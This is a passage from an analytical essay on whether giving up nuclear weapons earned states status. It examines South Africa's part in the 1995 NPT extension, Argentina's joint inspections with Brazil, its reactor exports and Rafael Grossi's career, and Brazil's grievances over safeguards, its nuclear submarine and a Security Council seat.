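The United States encouraged South Africa mostly by giving it attention. President George H. W. Bush wrote to de Klerk about the treaty in July 1990. De Klerk's reply, summarised in *Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush* (1990), committed South Africa to disarmament and suggested a nuclear-weapon-free zone. When South Africa announced its accession, Bush praised de Klerk's "statesmanship and vision" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

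Praise of this kind did not end South Africa's isolation. The country joined the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, only in 1994, the year of its first democratic election, and regained its seat on the IAEA's board in 1995. Apartheid had caused the isolation, so disarmament alone could not have ended it. Pik Botha seems to have understood this, since he put Mandela's release first.

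### A treaty with an expiry date

The NPT's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. Its members had to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for a series of fixed periods. The United States, its allies and Russia wanted an indefinite extension. Many non-aligned governments preferred a shorter extension, because a treaty that might lapse gave them some leverage over nuclear powers that had been slow to disarm. Alva Myrdal had wanted to keep similar leverage for Sweden in the 1960s.

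South Africa had never attended a review conference. The foreign ministry's non-proliferation office had five officials, and Peter Goosen, who led it, later described them as "complete babes in the wood".

In September 1994 the chair of a preparatory meeting asked South Africa for a legal analysis of the options for extending the treaty. Goosen presented it the following January, and most of it dealt with what became known as the third option. Under this option, the treaty would continue through successive fixed periods, each beginning only if a majority of members voted for it. The treaty could in principle last forever, but the nuclear powers would have to ask the other members to renew it at regular intervals.

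People still disagree about whether this was South African policy. Du Preez (2026), who handled the treaty at the foreign ministry, says in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that those who think it was have misread a legal opinion. In February 1995 he drafted a memorandum recommending the third option, but he says the foreign minister never approved it. Onderco and Van Wyk found that the diplomats still pursued the option as a "private position" until two weeks before the conference. The diplomats told foreign colleagues that South Africa favoured "perpetual" extension, which most took to mean indefinite.

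South Africa's diplomats were vague on purpose, because they were trying to create a role that nobody had offered them. The February memorandum advised against revealing the country's position too early, so that South Africa could mediate between the two camps and "gain maximum political mileage". The diplomats expected many governments to want extension periods of five years and the Americans to accept nothing under twenty-five, and they planned to break the deadlock by proposing fifteen.

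### Mbeki overrules his diplomats

Mandela received two American letters in February 1995. In one, General Colin Powell, who had recently retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that history would not be kind if the treaty did not become permanent. In the other, President Bill Clinton linked extension to things South Africa wanted, including a ban on nuclear tests and further cuts in American and Russian arsenals. Vice President Al Gore also wrote to his counterpart, Thabo Mbeki. Du Preez told Onderco in *Oral History Interview with Jean duPreez* (2018) that Mbeki's legal adviser rang him to ask what this conference was. Du Preez and Goosen took the chance to suggest a meeting.

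The meeting took place on 1 April at a government guest house in Pretoria, where Goosen laid out the options. Alfred Nzo, the foreign minister, preferred a limited extension. According to du Preez, Nzo's adviser Abdul Minty, who had campaigned against apartheid and its nuclear programme for decades, argued for a single fixed period. Minty has since said that he supported indefinite extension. Mbeki surprised the officials by rejecting these proposals. He said the treaty was too important to put at risk, and that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was like a basic human right. South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions and propose a set of principles alongside it.

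Goosen and du Preez had one night to write them. Their draft probably resembled the eight points that Nzo later presented:

- a renewed commitment to non-proliferation
- stronger safeguards
- access to peaceful nuclear energy
- a ban on producing fissile material for weapons
- cuts in nuclear arsenals
- a comprehensive test ban
- regional nuclear-weapon-free zones
- assurances that nuclear powers would not attack states without the weapons

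They also proposed a stronger review process, so that members would examine progress between the five-yearly conferences as well as at them.

The conference opened in New York on 17 April. Some members of South Africa's delegation tried to reach Mbeki to have the position changed, but failed, and Nzo announced the position on 19 April. He offered the principles as a yardstick for progress on disarmament, and stressed that they would not amend the treaty. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked the South Africans to write a first draft that he could use in his consultations. About 25 delegations then worked through eleven versions and agreed on a text on 3 May. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, and adopted the principles, the new review process and a resolution on the Middle East.

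Onderco and Van Wyk think the extension would probably have passed even if South Africa had opposed it, since it needed about 90 votes and German diplomats had counted 101 firm supporters. Du Preez is less sure. Canada had collected 103 signatures for indefinite extension, but its list was private, and some delegates admitted to signing without instructions from home. Two advocacy groups that surveyed public statements found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour.

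The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both credit South Africa with how the treaty was extended. Onderco and Nuti (2020), in *Extending the NPT?*, show that Western governments had concentrated on lobbying and voting rules and had prepared no package to win over their opponents. South Africa supplied one. Without that package, members would probably still have extended the treaty, but after a bitter fight over how to vote, and many would have trusted the treaty less. South Africa had a good deal of influence for a country at its first review conference.

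### The claim of American pressure

Some scholars think Mbeki changed course because the US government pressured him. He visited the United States from 26 February to 3 March, a month before the Pretoria meeting, to open a joint commission with Gore. According to someone who was there, Clinton told him that permanent renewal was "my top foreign policy priority, and I need your help".

Du Preez says that neither he nor his colleagues in both governments have seen evidence that American pressure influenced the decision, which he attributes to Mbeki's belief about human rights. His denial is less conclusive than it sounds, because he told Onderco in 2018 that the diplomats did not know what Mbeki and Gore had said to each other, or whether Mbeki had made a promise.

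Onderco and Van Wyk could not interview Mbeki or find the South African records of the visit. They point out that the Americans lobbied about seventy other countries, and that South Africa, as a new member of the Non-Aligned Movement, had good reason to side with it. But senior South African officials said at the time that Mbeki sympathised with Clinton's view, and Mbeki cared about relations with Washington. Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that pressure may have contributed to the decision but was not the only cause.

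That seems right. The American letters brought the question to Mbeki's attention, which his diplomats had not managed to do, and the visit must have made it more important to him. There is no sign of a bargain, though. Washington kept its sanctions on the South African arms company Denel, one of Mbeki's concerns on the trip, until 1997. South Africa itself decided to propose principles, even if their content owed something to Canada. Goosen had discussed how to hold the nuclear powers to account with a Canadian diplomat, Sven Jurschewsky, over a pool table in England in 1993.

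### What leadership brought

South Africa's role in extending the treaty improved its standing with some governments and damaged it with others. Du Preez quotes the New York Times describing the country in May 1995 as a new leader in the developing world. But non-aligned governments meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference heavily criticised it for breaking ranks, and du Preez told Onderco that it remained something of a pariah among them for quite a while.

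In *The South African concept on nukes*, Minty (1995) wrote that South Africa was now widely expected to play a key role in disarmament. To some extent it did, helping to found the New Agenda Coalition in 1998 and holding the ban treaty's presidency in 2026. Minty became the first chair of the body that oversees Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone.

South Africa attended its first meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on controls, in March 1995. This was before the treaty conference, so membership was probably not another reward for South Africa's part in it. Du Preez recalls that American support was essential for entry and that the Americans set conditions. "Promises were made, promises were not kept," he said. Membership also had practical value for South Africa, which had nuclear technology to sell.

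Minty's 2009 candidacy for director general of the IAEA showed the limits of South Africa's standing. In March neither he nor Yukiya Amano of Japan won the required two-thirds majority of the Board, and Amano won in July. In *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* (2009), made after the March vote, Minty said that governments which talked of partnership with the developing world had not acted on it. The result suggests that having destroyed an arsenal gave South Africa's candidate no decisive advantage over a rival from a rich American ally, though it was hardly a judgment on nuclear restraint, since Japan had no nuclear weapons either.

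Readmission and leadership come out differently on the five questions:

| Question | Readmission | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| When was it available? | Mostly from 1994, after disarmament | From April 1995 |
| Who could grant or withdraw it? | Many governments, acting separately or through the UN and IAEA | Dhanapala and the other delegations |
| Did the decision-makers value it? | Yes, in private by 1988 and in public by 1991 | The foreign ministry did in 1988; there is no evidence that de Klerk did |
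| What material benefit came with it? | Renewed nuclear cooperation and trade | Little directly |
| How long did it last? | Since 1994, though Washington now disputes it | Strongest from 1995 to 2000 |

Several things probably contributed to South Africa's role in 1995, including Mandela's reputation, the new democracy and the country's ties to both camps. Renunciation also helped, since Nzo could tell the conference that South Africa had destroyed its weapons because it trusted the treaty to keep it safe. But the role went to an ANC government that had never controlled the weapons, and De Klerk could not have disarmed to gain it, because nobody in 1989 could have foreseen it.

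By helping to make the treaty permanent, South Africa also gave up the threat of letting it expire, in return for principles that the nuclear powers could neglect. Minty later said in Onderco's *Oral History Interview with Abdul Minty* (2017) that those powers "were really not interested in making that kind of progress". Du Preez, however, argues that the alternative might have been worse. If the treaty had been extended for 25-year periods instead, members would have had to agree on a renewal at their 2022 conference, where they could not agree on a final document.

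### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa kept some material that could go into a bomb. NTI records that the country still holds highly enriched uranium for civil use, so Onderco and Van Wyk's statement that it downgraded its enriched uranium to make it unsuitable for weapons can't be true of the whole stock. Douglas Birch and R. Jeffrey Smith of the Center for Public Integrity, whose 2015 investigation NTI cites, reported that South Africa had rebuffed repeated demands from American governments to hand the uranium over.

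One explanation is hedging, which means keeping some of the means to reverse the decision. Enriching the uranium is the hard part of making a gun-type bomb, so a state with a stock of enriched uranium could rebuild such a weapon much faster than one starting from nothing. But the material is under safeguards, and inspectors would probably notice if someone moved it. No South African government since 1994 has shown any interest in having the weapons back.

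Pride may explain the refusals just as well as caution does. The non-proliferation policy that Goosen and du Preez wrote for the new government aimed to make South Africa a "responsible possessor of advanced technology". When a government with thousands of warheads asks South Africa to surrender its uranium, the request implies that the country is not responsible enough to hold it. On this reading, South Africa kept the uranium partly to defend the status it had gained by giving up its weapons. Either way, respect from other governments did not persuade it to give up the uranium.

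### Shut out of the G20

The United States has barred South Africa from the G20 summit, a meeting of the leaders of major economies, due in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026. The American guest list adds Poland, according to the Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

The Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. President Donald Trump has baselessly accused the country of allowing a genocide of white farmers, and has attacked its land law, its ties with Iran and its genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. He boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the two governments then quarrelled over who should receive the G20 presidency from South Africa. Trump announced that South Africa was "not a country worthy of Membership anywhere". His administration has also expelled the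 South African ambassador, started phasing out money for HIV treatment and announced the country's suspension from the main US trade programme for Africa, according to Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Other governments have taken South Africa's side. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called for Washington to invite it to the G20 summit. In ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026), South Africa's envoy, Anil Sooklal, argues that no country has the right to change the G20's membership on its own. By October, Roelf Meyer, South Africa's new ambassador in Washington, was saying that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host (Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026)).

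So the standing that South Africa earned by giving up its bombs did not protect it in an unrelated dispute with the country that had most encouraged it to disarm. Its defenders pointed to its founding membership of the G20, which it owes to its economy and region rather than to disarmament. But this does not show that the bombs would have served it better. The apartheid government had them in 1986, when the US Congress imposed sweeping sanctions on it, and by 1988 its foreign ministry was citing those sanctions as proof that the weapons did not work.

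## Argentina as joint inspector, exporter and holder of high office

South Africa's influence peaked at a single conference. Argentina's nuclear roles have lasted longer because they rest on work it keeps doing. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants, Argentina sells research reactors, and an Argentine diplomat, Rafael Grossi, has run the IAEA since 2019. Argentina already had much of the skill these roles require when it gave up its ambiguous military projects in 1990, so it isn't obvious how much giving them up helped it gain these roles.

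### From visits to inspections

Argentina and Brazil signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980, when generals ruled both countries. The agreement did not open their secret plants. In November 1983, after telling Brazil's government, Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia.

The civilian presidents of Argentina and Brazil went further. On 30 November 1985 Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney signed the Iguazú Declaration, which Cabada, in *Argentina y Brasil*, calls the foundation stone of both nuclear cooperation and the Mercosur trade bloc. Alfonsín took Sarney to the Pilcaniyeu plant in July 1987, and in April 1988 Sarney received him at Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment site. Neither visit included any measurement of uranium, but each president showed a rival the plant he had most reason to hide.

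Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor de Mello of Brazil renounced nuclear explosives in November 1990 and agreed to keep common accounts of their countries' nuclear material. On 18 July 1991 the two countries created an agency to check those accounts, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that placed all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. It took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

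In the United Nations' *Status de Observador para la Agencia Brasileño-Argentina de Contabilidad y Control* (2025), Brazil credits the return to democracy with saving the region from an arms race. This somewhat understates the role of the military governments, which had settled the River Plate dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. But no military government in either country let in the other country's inspectors.

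### How the two countries inspect each other

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check facilities in each other's countries. Each country supplies about 50 inspectors, who belong to ABACC only while working for it, according to *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (2025), by the two countries' ambassadors to the UN, Tropepi and Danese.

ABACC's staff compare their findings with the accounts each national authority submits, send samples to laboratories in both countries, and pass the accounting data to the IAEA. An Argentine and a Brazilian jointly head each technical section. A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians oversees them and must tell both governments about any anomaly. The two governments split ABACC's costs equally.

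The system covers 76 sites, 51 in Argentina and 25 in Brazil, including five for enriching uranium. By early 2025 its inspectors had carried out more than 3,600 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced, according to ABACC's *General Statement of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (2025).

These figures measure effort, so an outsider can't use them to judge whether ABACC would catch a cheat. Friendly governments have less reason than rivals to watch each other closely, and might be tempted to overlook each other's lapses or even to cheat together. The main protection against this is the IAEA, which also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions.

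Inspectors at enrichment plants need samples of uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound that is awkward to ship. ABACC developed the Cristallini method, which traps the compound on alumina pellets and is cheaper and less intrusive than the older procedure. ABACC tested the method with the IAEA at Brazil's commercial enrichment plant before adopting it.

### Why mutual inspection was easier to accept

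Argentine diplomats used to call the NPT the disarmament of the disarmed. They objected to its unequal inspection rules, under which submitting to inspection marked a state as lower in rank.

ABACC removed that implication by having Argentina and Brazil inspect each other on the same terms. The two countries still accepted outside inspection, agreeing to IAEA safeguards within five months of creating ABACC. Tropepi and Danese boast that they are among the most inspected countries in the world. Much of the earlier objection must therefore have been to the terms of inspection rather than to the presence of inspectors.

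Joint inspection through ABACC offered Argentina and Brazil dignity, and it also let each government learn what the other was doing. That knowledge probably mattered more to their security than certification by the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Brazil has since used ABACC as an argument against signing the Additional Protocol. Rivals who wanted to inspect each other's AI data centres might copy this system of mutual inspection.

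ABACC gained international recognition slowly. In 2011 the IAEA gave it observer status, which Euratom was the only other safeguards agency to hold. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution marking ABACC's thirtieth anniversary. Brazil's foreign ministry welcomed the resolution as recognition by the international community.

Argentina and Brazil's request in August 2025 for ABACC to have observer status at the General Assembly went less well. Only Cabo Verde, Honduras and Timor-Leste joined them as sponsors. The American delegation made a statement on the request in October, and Brazil used its right of reply. On 21 November Brazil announced that the sponsors would not pursue the request that session but might return to it, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The outcome was probably not a judgment on ABACC, since the Americans had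 also spoken on the five other organisations whose requests came up the same day in October, including a tropical timber body and an African bank, and none of the five got observer status that session either.

### Reactors for sale

INVAP, a company in Bariloche owned by the province of Río Negro, grew out of the national atomic energy commission in 1976. It secretly built the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and also learned to build research reactors, small reactors used to make medical isotopes, test materials and train staff.

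| Customer | Reactor and thermal power | Agreed | First ran | Argentina's position at the time of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | RP-0 (near zero) and RP-10 (10 MW) | 1977 | 1978 and 1988 | Before renunciation |
| Algeria | NUR (1 MW) | 1985 | 1989 | Before renunciation |
| Egypt | ETRR-2 (22 MW) | 1992 | 1997 | After renunciation, outside the NPT |
| Australia | OPAL (20 MW) | 2000 | 2006 | NPT member |
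| Netherlands | PALLAS (25 MW) | 2018 | Not finished | NPT member |

Argentina's atomic energy commission led the Peruvian project, with INVAP as a supplier. Argentina was exporting reactors more than a decade before it renounced anything, so its reputation as an exporter can't have begun as a reward for doing so. Neither Argentina nor Algeria belonged to the NPT when they made their reactor deal, although the IAEA did inspect the reactor.

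Renunciation probably mattered more to the later sales. In 2000 INVAP beat Siemens, the French company Technicatome and Canada's atomic energy company to the Australian contract, worth about $180 million. Australia has long campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it would hardly have bought a reactor from a country that still enriched uranium out of inspectors' sight. But INVAP still needed a good design and a good price. Soon after the reactor started up, its operators had to shut it down for ten months in 2007 and 2008 because some fuel plates had come loose. The Dutch chose INVAP anyway, for a contract estimated at the time at around $400 million.

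Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994. Two years earlier the group's members had agreed to sell reactors only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material, so Argentina could no longer sell them to countries without such safeguards, as Algeria had been in the 1980s. In return Argentina got a say in the group's rules, which are made by consensus, and became a more acceptable partner for companies in other member states.

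Its most painful lost sale came before it joined. Early in 1992, under American pressure, Menem's government stopped INVAP from shipping about $18 million of equipment to Iran for processing uranium and making reactor fuel. It also dropped plans to sell Syria a reactor. In 2006 Argentine prosecutors alleged that Iran had ordered the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires partly in revenge for the cancelled nuclear contracts. The bombing killed 85 people. Iran denies any involvement.

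If Freedman is right about status symbols, exporting reactors should win recognition more readily than speeches about restraint. The Australian sale gives this some support, since a rich country with several suppliers to choose from relied on Argentine engineering for its medical isotopes. But the recognition is narrow. Nuclear officials know INVAP well, but few other people outside Argentina have heard of it, whereas Alva Myrdal won a Nobel prize. INVAP would presumably have taken the Australian order even if both governments had kept it secret, because the order would still have paid its wages, which suggests that the exports are mainly a business and status is a secondary benefit.

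### The missile that had no substitute

The Argentine air force lost more than the nuclear engineers did. During the 1980s it developed the Condor II, a ballistic missile meant to carry about half a tonne roughly 1,000 kilometres. Egypt and Iraq provided money, and European companies helped with the work. The United States, Israel and Britain, which had fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, disliked the project.

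Menem's government cancelled the Condor missile in May 1991, over the air force's objections, and later sent its remaining parts abroad for destruction. In November 1993 Argentina joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of missiles and their components.

The decree that ended the missile also created a civilian space agency, CONAE, which took over the rocket plant in Córdoba province. CONAE hired INVAP to build satellites, and NASA launched the early ones. Cooperation on that scale would have been unlikely while Argentina was building missiles with Iraq. The cancellation therefore gave INVAP a second line of work, but the rocket engineers got no equivalent, because Argentina still had no launcher of its own. Brazil joined the same regime in 1995 and kept its space rocket programme. Argentina may therefore have given up more than it had to, although the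 Condor's buyers made it harder to pass off as a civilian project.

### Grossi and the two offices

Grossi joined the foreign service in 1985 and came to nuclear policy through a programme that the foreign ministry ran with INVAP. He later chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When Yukiya Amano died in office in 2019, the IAEA's Board chose Grossi to succeed him by 24 votes out of 35. He was the first Latin American to hold the post.

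Rafael Grossi's long career in the field explains his 2019 election as head of the IAEA better than gratitude for Argentina's renunciation of nuclear weapons 29 years earlier. Still, renunciation may have been a precondition. Argentina could not have chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group without joining it, and by 2019 a candidate from a country outside the NPT would have had trouble persuading other governments to let him judge their compliance with it. Sigvard Eklund of Sweden did not have this problem when he took over the IAEA in 1961, because the treaty did not yet exist.

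Argentina then nominated Grossi for Secretary-General of the United Nations, to succeed António Guterres on 1 January 2027. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and any of its five permanent members can block one. *Grynspan se consolida como principal candidata y Grossi sigue a la expectativa* (Idiart, 2026) reports that Grossi came second to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica in the council's eighth informal ballot, early in November 2026. The next ballot, on 20 November, unlike the eighth, distinguished the permanent members' votes, and three of them apparently opposed Grossi, according to Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026).

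In the tenth ballot, on 30 November, Grossi received seven votes of encouragement and eight of discouragement, again including three from permanent members. Grynspan received eleven of encouragement and four of discouragement. The council had still not agreed on anyone by 4 December. A UN specialist at the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that most diplomats were concentrating on Grynspan and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

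Renunciation does not seem to have counted for much in this contest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* points to an informal regional rotation that favours Latin America and the Caribbean this time. That helps Grynspan as much as Grossi, and her country, Costa Rica, never had a nuclear weapons programme to give up. The ballots are secret, so nobody outside the council knows which three permanent members voted against Grossi or why. Running the IAEA may have hurt him, since it involved him in their disputes over Iran and the Russian-occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine.

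### How much was a reward

Menem's government wanted foreign investment and good relations with Washington, and nuclear restraint was one part of a much wider policy change. Argentina sent ships to the Gulf in 1990, left the Non-Aligned Movement in 1991 and became a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States in 1998. Carlos Escudé, a political scientist who advised the foreign minister, argued that a weak country should stop picking symbolic fights with strong ones, because those fights hurt its own citizens. On this view, Argentina had cared too much about status and needed to care less about it rather than find another source of it.

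ABACC fits the idea of a status substitute better, because it was designed to make Argentina equal with Brazil and with the treaty's members. The two countries created that role themselves, and either could end it by withdrawing, which gives each some hold over the other. INVAP's customers decide whether Argentina remains an exporter, and the IAEA's Board and the Security Council decide whether Grossi holds high office. The inspections have lasted 35 years and the exports nearly 50, while Grossi's office will pass to someone else when his term ends.

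Argentina gained more materially than Sweden or Switzerland did, and more of the benefit reached the people whose work was threatened by renunciation. The company that had built Argentina's secret enrichment plant went on to build Egypt's reactor. It won the contract after an economic crisis had forced it to cut much of its workforce. Its engineers could keep working in their field, so they had less reason than the air force to resent the new policy.

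That also means Argentina kept much of what a weapons programme would need. In 2010 it announced that it would revive the idle enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The plant is under safeguards, and ABACC's inspectors there are Brazilian.

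## Brazil's continuing grievances

Brazil and Argentina share the nuclear inspection agency ABACC and a near-permanent place on the IAEA's board, yet Brazilian officials still complain that the nuclear order treats their country unfairly.

A state has a status grievance when others treat it as having a lower rank than it thinks it deserves. The grievance depends on what the government believes others owe it, unlike Galtung's status disequilibrium, which an outsider can measure by comparing the state's ranks on several scales.

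Duarte (2017) comes close to describing a grievance in *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts*, writing that Brazil sees itself as a significant world player whose influence "has not been commensurate with its size and resources". By then Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat, had held two of the most respected posts in the field, as president of the 2005 NPT review conference and then head of the UN's disarmament office.

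Brazil's grievance is older than nuclear weapons, so renouncing them didn't create it. In 1926 Brazil announced that it was leaving the League of Nations after failing to get a permanent seat on the League's Council. In the 1960s, on the same Geneva committee as Sweden, it objected that the draft NPT divided the world into two fixed classes of state. It stayed out of the treaty until 1998, when it joined and so formally accepted a place in the lower class.

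### Why Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol

Brazil has never accepted an Additional Protocol, and it explained why in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), its report to that year's review conference.

The Brazilian Congress approved the NPT on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would disarm, and they have not. States that have "already forgone the nuclear-weapons option" have kept their commitments, so nobody should use fears of proliferation as a pretext for giving them new duties. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy therefore rules out stronger safeguards until the nuclear-weapon states have made progress on disarmament.

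Alva Myrdal made a similar argument for Sweden in the 1960s, when it could still threaten to keep its weapons option open. Brazil gave up that threat when it joined the treaty, but it can still withhold its consent to extra inspections.

In a statement to the review conference on 5 May, Brazil (2026) repeated that the protocols are voluntary and can't be a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. It also cited the IAEA's consistent finding that nobody had diverted Brazil's declared nuclear material. But the protocols are meant to detect undeclared material, which ABACC can't rule out by checking the same accounts as the IAEA.

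Other governments have some reason to ask Brazil for more. In 1984, under military rule, Brazil dug tunnels for nuclear tests in the Serra do Cachimbo, in Pará, and a parliamentary inquiry later looked into an alleged shipment of uranium to Iraq, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025). But Brazil has since opened all its declared plants, and by its own count it receives about 60 inspections a year.

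Brazil is right that the Additional Protocol is optional. The protocol is harder to see as a mark of low rank, because Germany and Japan have accepted one, and so has South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons. Even Ban Monitor's *Brazil*, from a project that shares the country's impatience with the nuclear powers, recommends that Brazil conclude one.

### The screens at Resende

Brazil's commercial enrichment plant is at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The navy designed its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the two main kinds of uranium.

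In 2004, before the plant opened, Brazil put screens around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them, saying it was protecting commercial secrets. The inspectors needed to see enough of the equipment to be sure nobody could divert uranium behind the screens. Under a compromise reached by the end of the year, they could examine the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves.

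The United States did not treat the dispute as evidence of a bomb programme. On a visit to Brazil that October, Secretary of State Colin Powell said the country did not belong in the same category as Iran or North Korea. Some outside experts suspected that the screens hid features copied from a European design, which would have been embarrassing but not a sign of a weapon.

The secrecy at Resende is weak evidence of a status grievance, because a company with a valuable design would want to hide it even if its country had all the recognition it wanted.

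### A submarine due in 2038

The navy also wants a nuclear-powered submarine armed with conventional weapons. Its nuclear programme began in 1979, stopped in the 1990s and resumed in 2007, and a partnership with France followed in 2008, according to the navy's chronology (Marinha do Brasil, 2025). A lack of money has delayed the submarine, which is now due in 2038 (Freitas, 2026, *Lula defende enriquecimento de urânio para fins pacíficos no Brasil*).

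No non-nuclear member of the NPT has operated a nuclear-powered submarine. Inspectors can't check the fuel in the usual way while it is at sea, but safeguards agreements allow states to use nuclear material for propulsion under special arrangements. Brazil has been negotiating these with the IAEA and ABACC since 2022. Inspectors must be able to verify that nobody has diverted the fuel, without learning secret details of the submarine.

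Australia may have nuclear-powered submarines before Brazil does. In September 2021 it announced the AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain, under which it plans to acquire eight. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, whereas Brazil's would use low-enriched fuel. But Australia has an Additional Protocol and won't enrich uranium or make the fuel itself.

Brazil's 2026 statement argued that there should be no "one-size-fits-all approach" and that nothing in the NPT forbids nuclear propulsion. It did not mention Australia, although Brazilians might naturally resent AUKUS for offering a US ally the nuclear-powered submarines their own navy had been trying to build for four decades. But AUKUS also helps Brazil, because governments that accept Australia's submarines will find it harder to object to Brazil's.

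Guimarães (2025), in *Australia and Brazil in the nuclear hierarchical order*, compares the two programmes and concludes that Australia seeks status as a middle power, while Brazil seeks technological autonomy. This counts against the view that Brazil wants its submarine for status, although Prosser lists autonomy as a dimension of status.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva cites both status and practical benefits in support of Brazil's nuclear submarine. On 19 August 2026, while campaigning for re-election, he visited the navy's nuclear centre at Aramar. He said that the submarine would put Brazil among the few countries that produce such vessels, alongside those with seats on the Security Council, and that a country of Brazil's size could not keep its head down all the time. He also said it would provide technology "to share and to sell", according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026). The navy's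 commander told the same audience that the programme supports 60,000 jobs. LatinNews' *Brazil’s Lula backs nuclear submarine development* (2026) quotes Lula calling the submarine an investment in sovereignty, technology, skilled work and knowledge.

Lula also had a security motive. Earlier that month he promised more defence spending so that nobody could invade Brazil and take away its president, as had happened elsewhere (MercoPress, *Lula pledges defense spending so no one invades Brazil*, 2026). His government feared American military intervention after Washington designated Brazil's two largest criminal gangs as terrorist organisations.

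### The Security Council seat

In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt suggested giving Brazil a sixth permanent seat on the planned Security Council, but Britain and the Soviet Union objected. Brazil has since served eleven two-year terms as an elected member, and in 2004 it joined Germany, India and Japan in a campaign for permanent seats.

In March 2005 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked governments to enlarge the Security Council. Nine days later, Cirincione and Vaynman (2005) argued in *Lock in Nuclear Successes* that decisions on new permanent members should give special weight to the candidates' contributions to non-proliferation. As further status rewards, they wanted state visits and major international meetings to go to countries that had helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They adapted the article from a longer report that Joseph Cirincione wrote with George Perkovich and three others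 for the Carnegie Endowment.

Cirincione and Vaynman's test might not have favoured Brazil. They wanted non-nuclear states to support, or at least not resist, stronger safeguards and new limits on producing weapons material. Brazil was resisting stronger safeguards, while Germany and Japan had already accepted Additional Protocols.

Governments never chose new permanent members, by this test or any other. Enlarging the Council means amending the UN Charter, which requires the support of two thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Council. The United States therefore could not award a seat on its own, as it could a state visit. In July 2005 the four candidates proposed six new permanent seats and offered to postpone the question of a veto for new members. The African Union, whose votes they needed, insisted that new permanent members have a veto. Regional rivals,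 including Pakistan, Italy and Argentina (Brazil's partner in ABACC), opposed permanent seats for their neighbours. China opposed a seat for Japan, while the United States supported one for Japan but did not support the four-country plan. The proposal never came to a vote.

### Iran's uranium and India's endorsement

In 2010 Brazil, again an elected member of the Council, tried to settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. On 17 May Lula and the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, announced an agreement in Tehran. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey and receive fuel for a research reactor in exchange. The next day the United States announced that the permanent members had agreed on new sanctions. The Council adopted them on 9 June by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining.

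Brazilian officials felt that Washington had misled them. In April President Barack Obama had written to Lula that a transfer of 1,200 kilograms would build confidence, and Brazil's government let the press see the letter. But the letter also said that the United States would keep pursuing sanctions. The transfer would have removed most of Iran's stock when Western governments first proposed the exchange in October 2009, but only about half by May. Iran also planned to keep enriching uranium to 20 per cent, a large step towards weapons grade.

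The Americans therefore had serious reasons to reject the agreement, though they could have raised them with Brazil more clearly beforehand. Brazil had made itself a mediator, but it needed the permanent members to accept it in that role. Iran accepted it, but the governments that controlled the sanctions didn't.

In November 2010 Obama told India's parliament that he looked forward to a reformed UN Security Council with India as a permanent member. In Brasília the following March, he expressed only appreciation for Brazil's wish for a seat. Washington probably favored India because it wanted a partner against China, and Brazil's vote against UN sanctions on Iran probably hurt its case. But India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, so Brazilians could easily conclude that a country gained more respect by building nuclear weapons than by forgoing them.

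### Calls to build a bomb

A few Brazilian politicians have recently reopened the question of nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Alexandre Silveira, the minister of mines and energy, said that Brazil might one day need them for its defence, according to Army Recognition. Sputnik's *Brazil Could Need Nuclear Power for National Defense* (2025) reports that he referred more vaguely to nuclear technology. Silveira pointed to Brazil's size and natural wealth but called the matter a long-term one, and his ministry later repeated that its concern was civilian uses.

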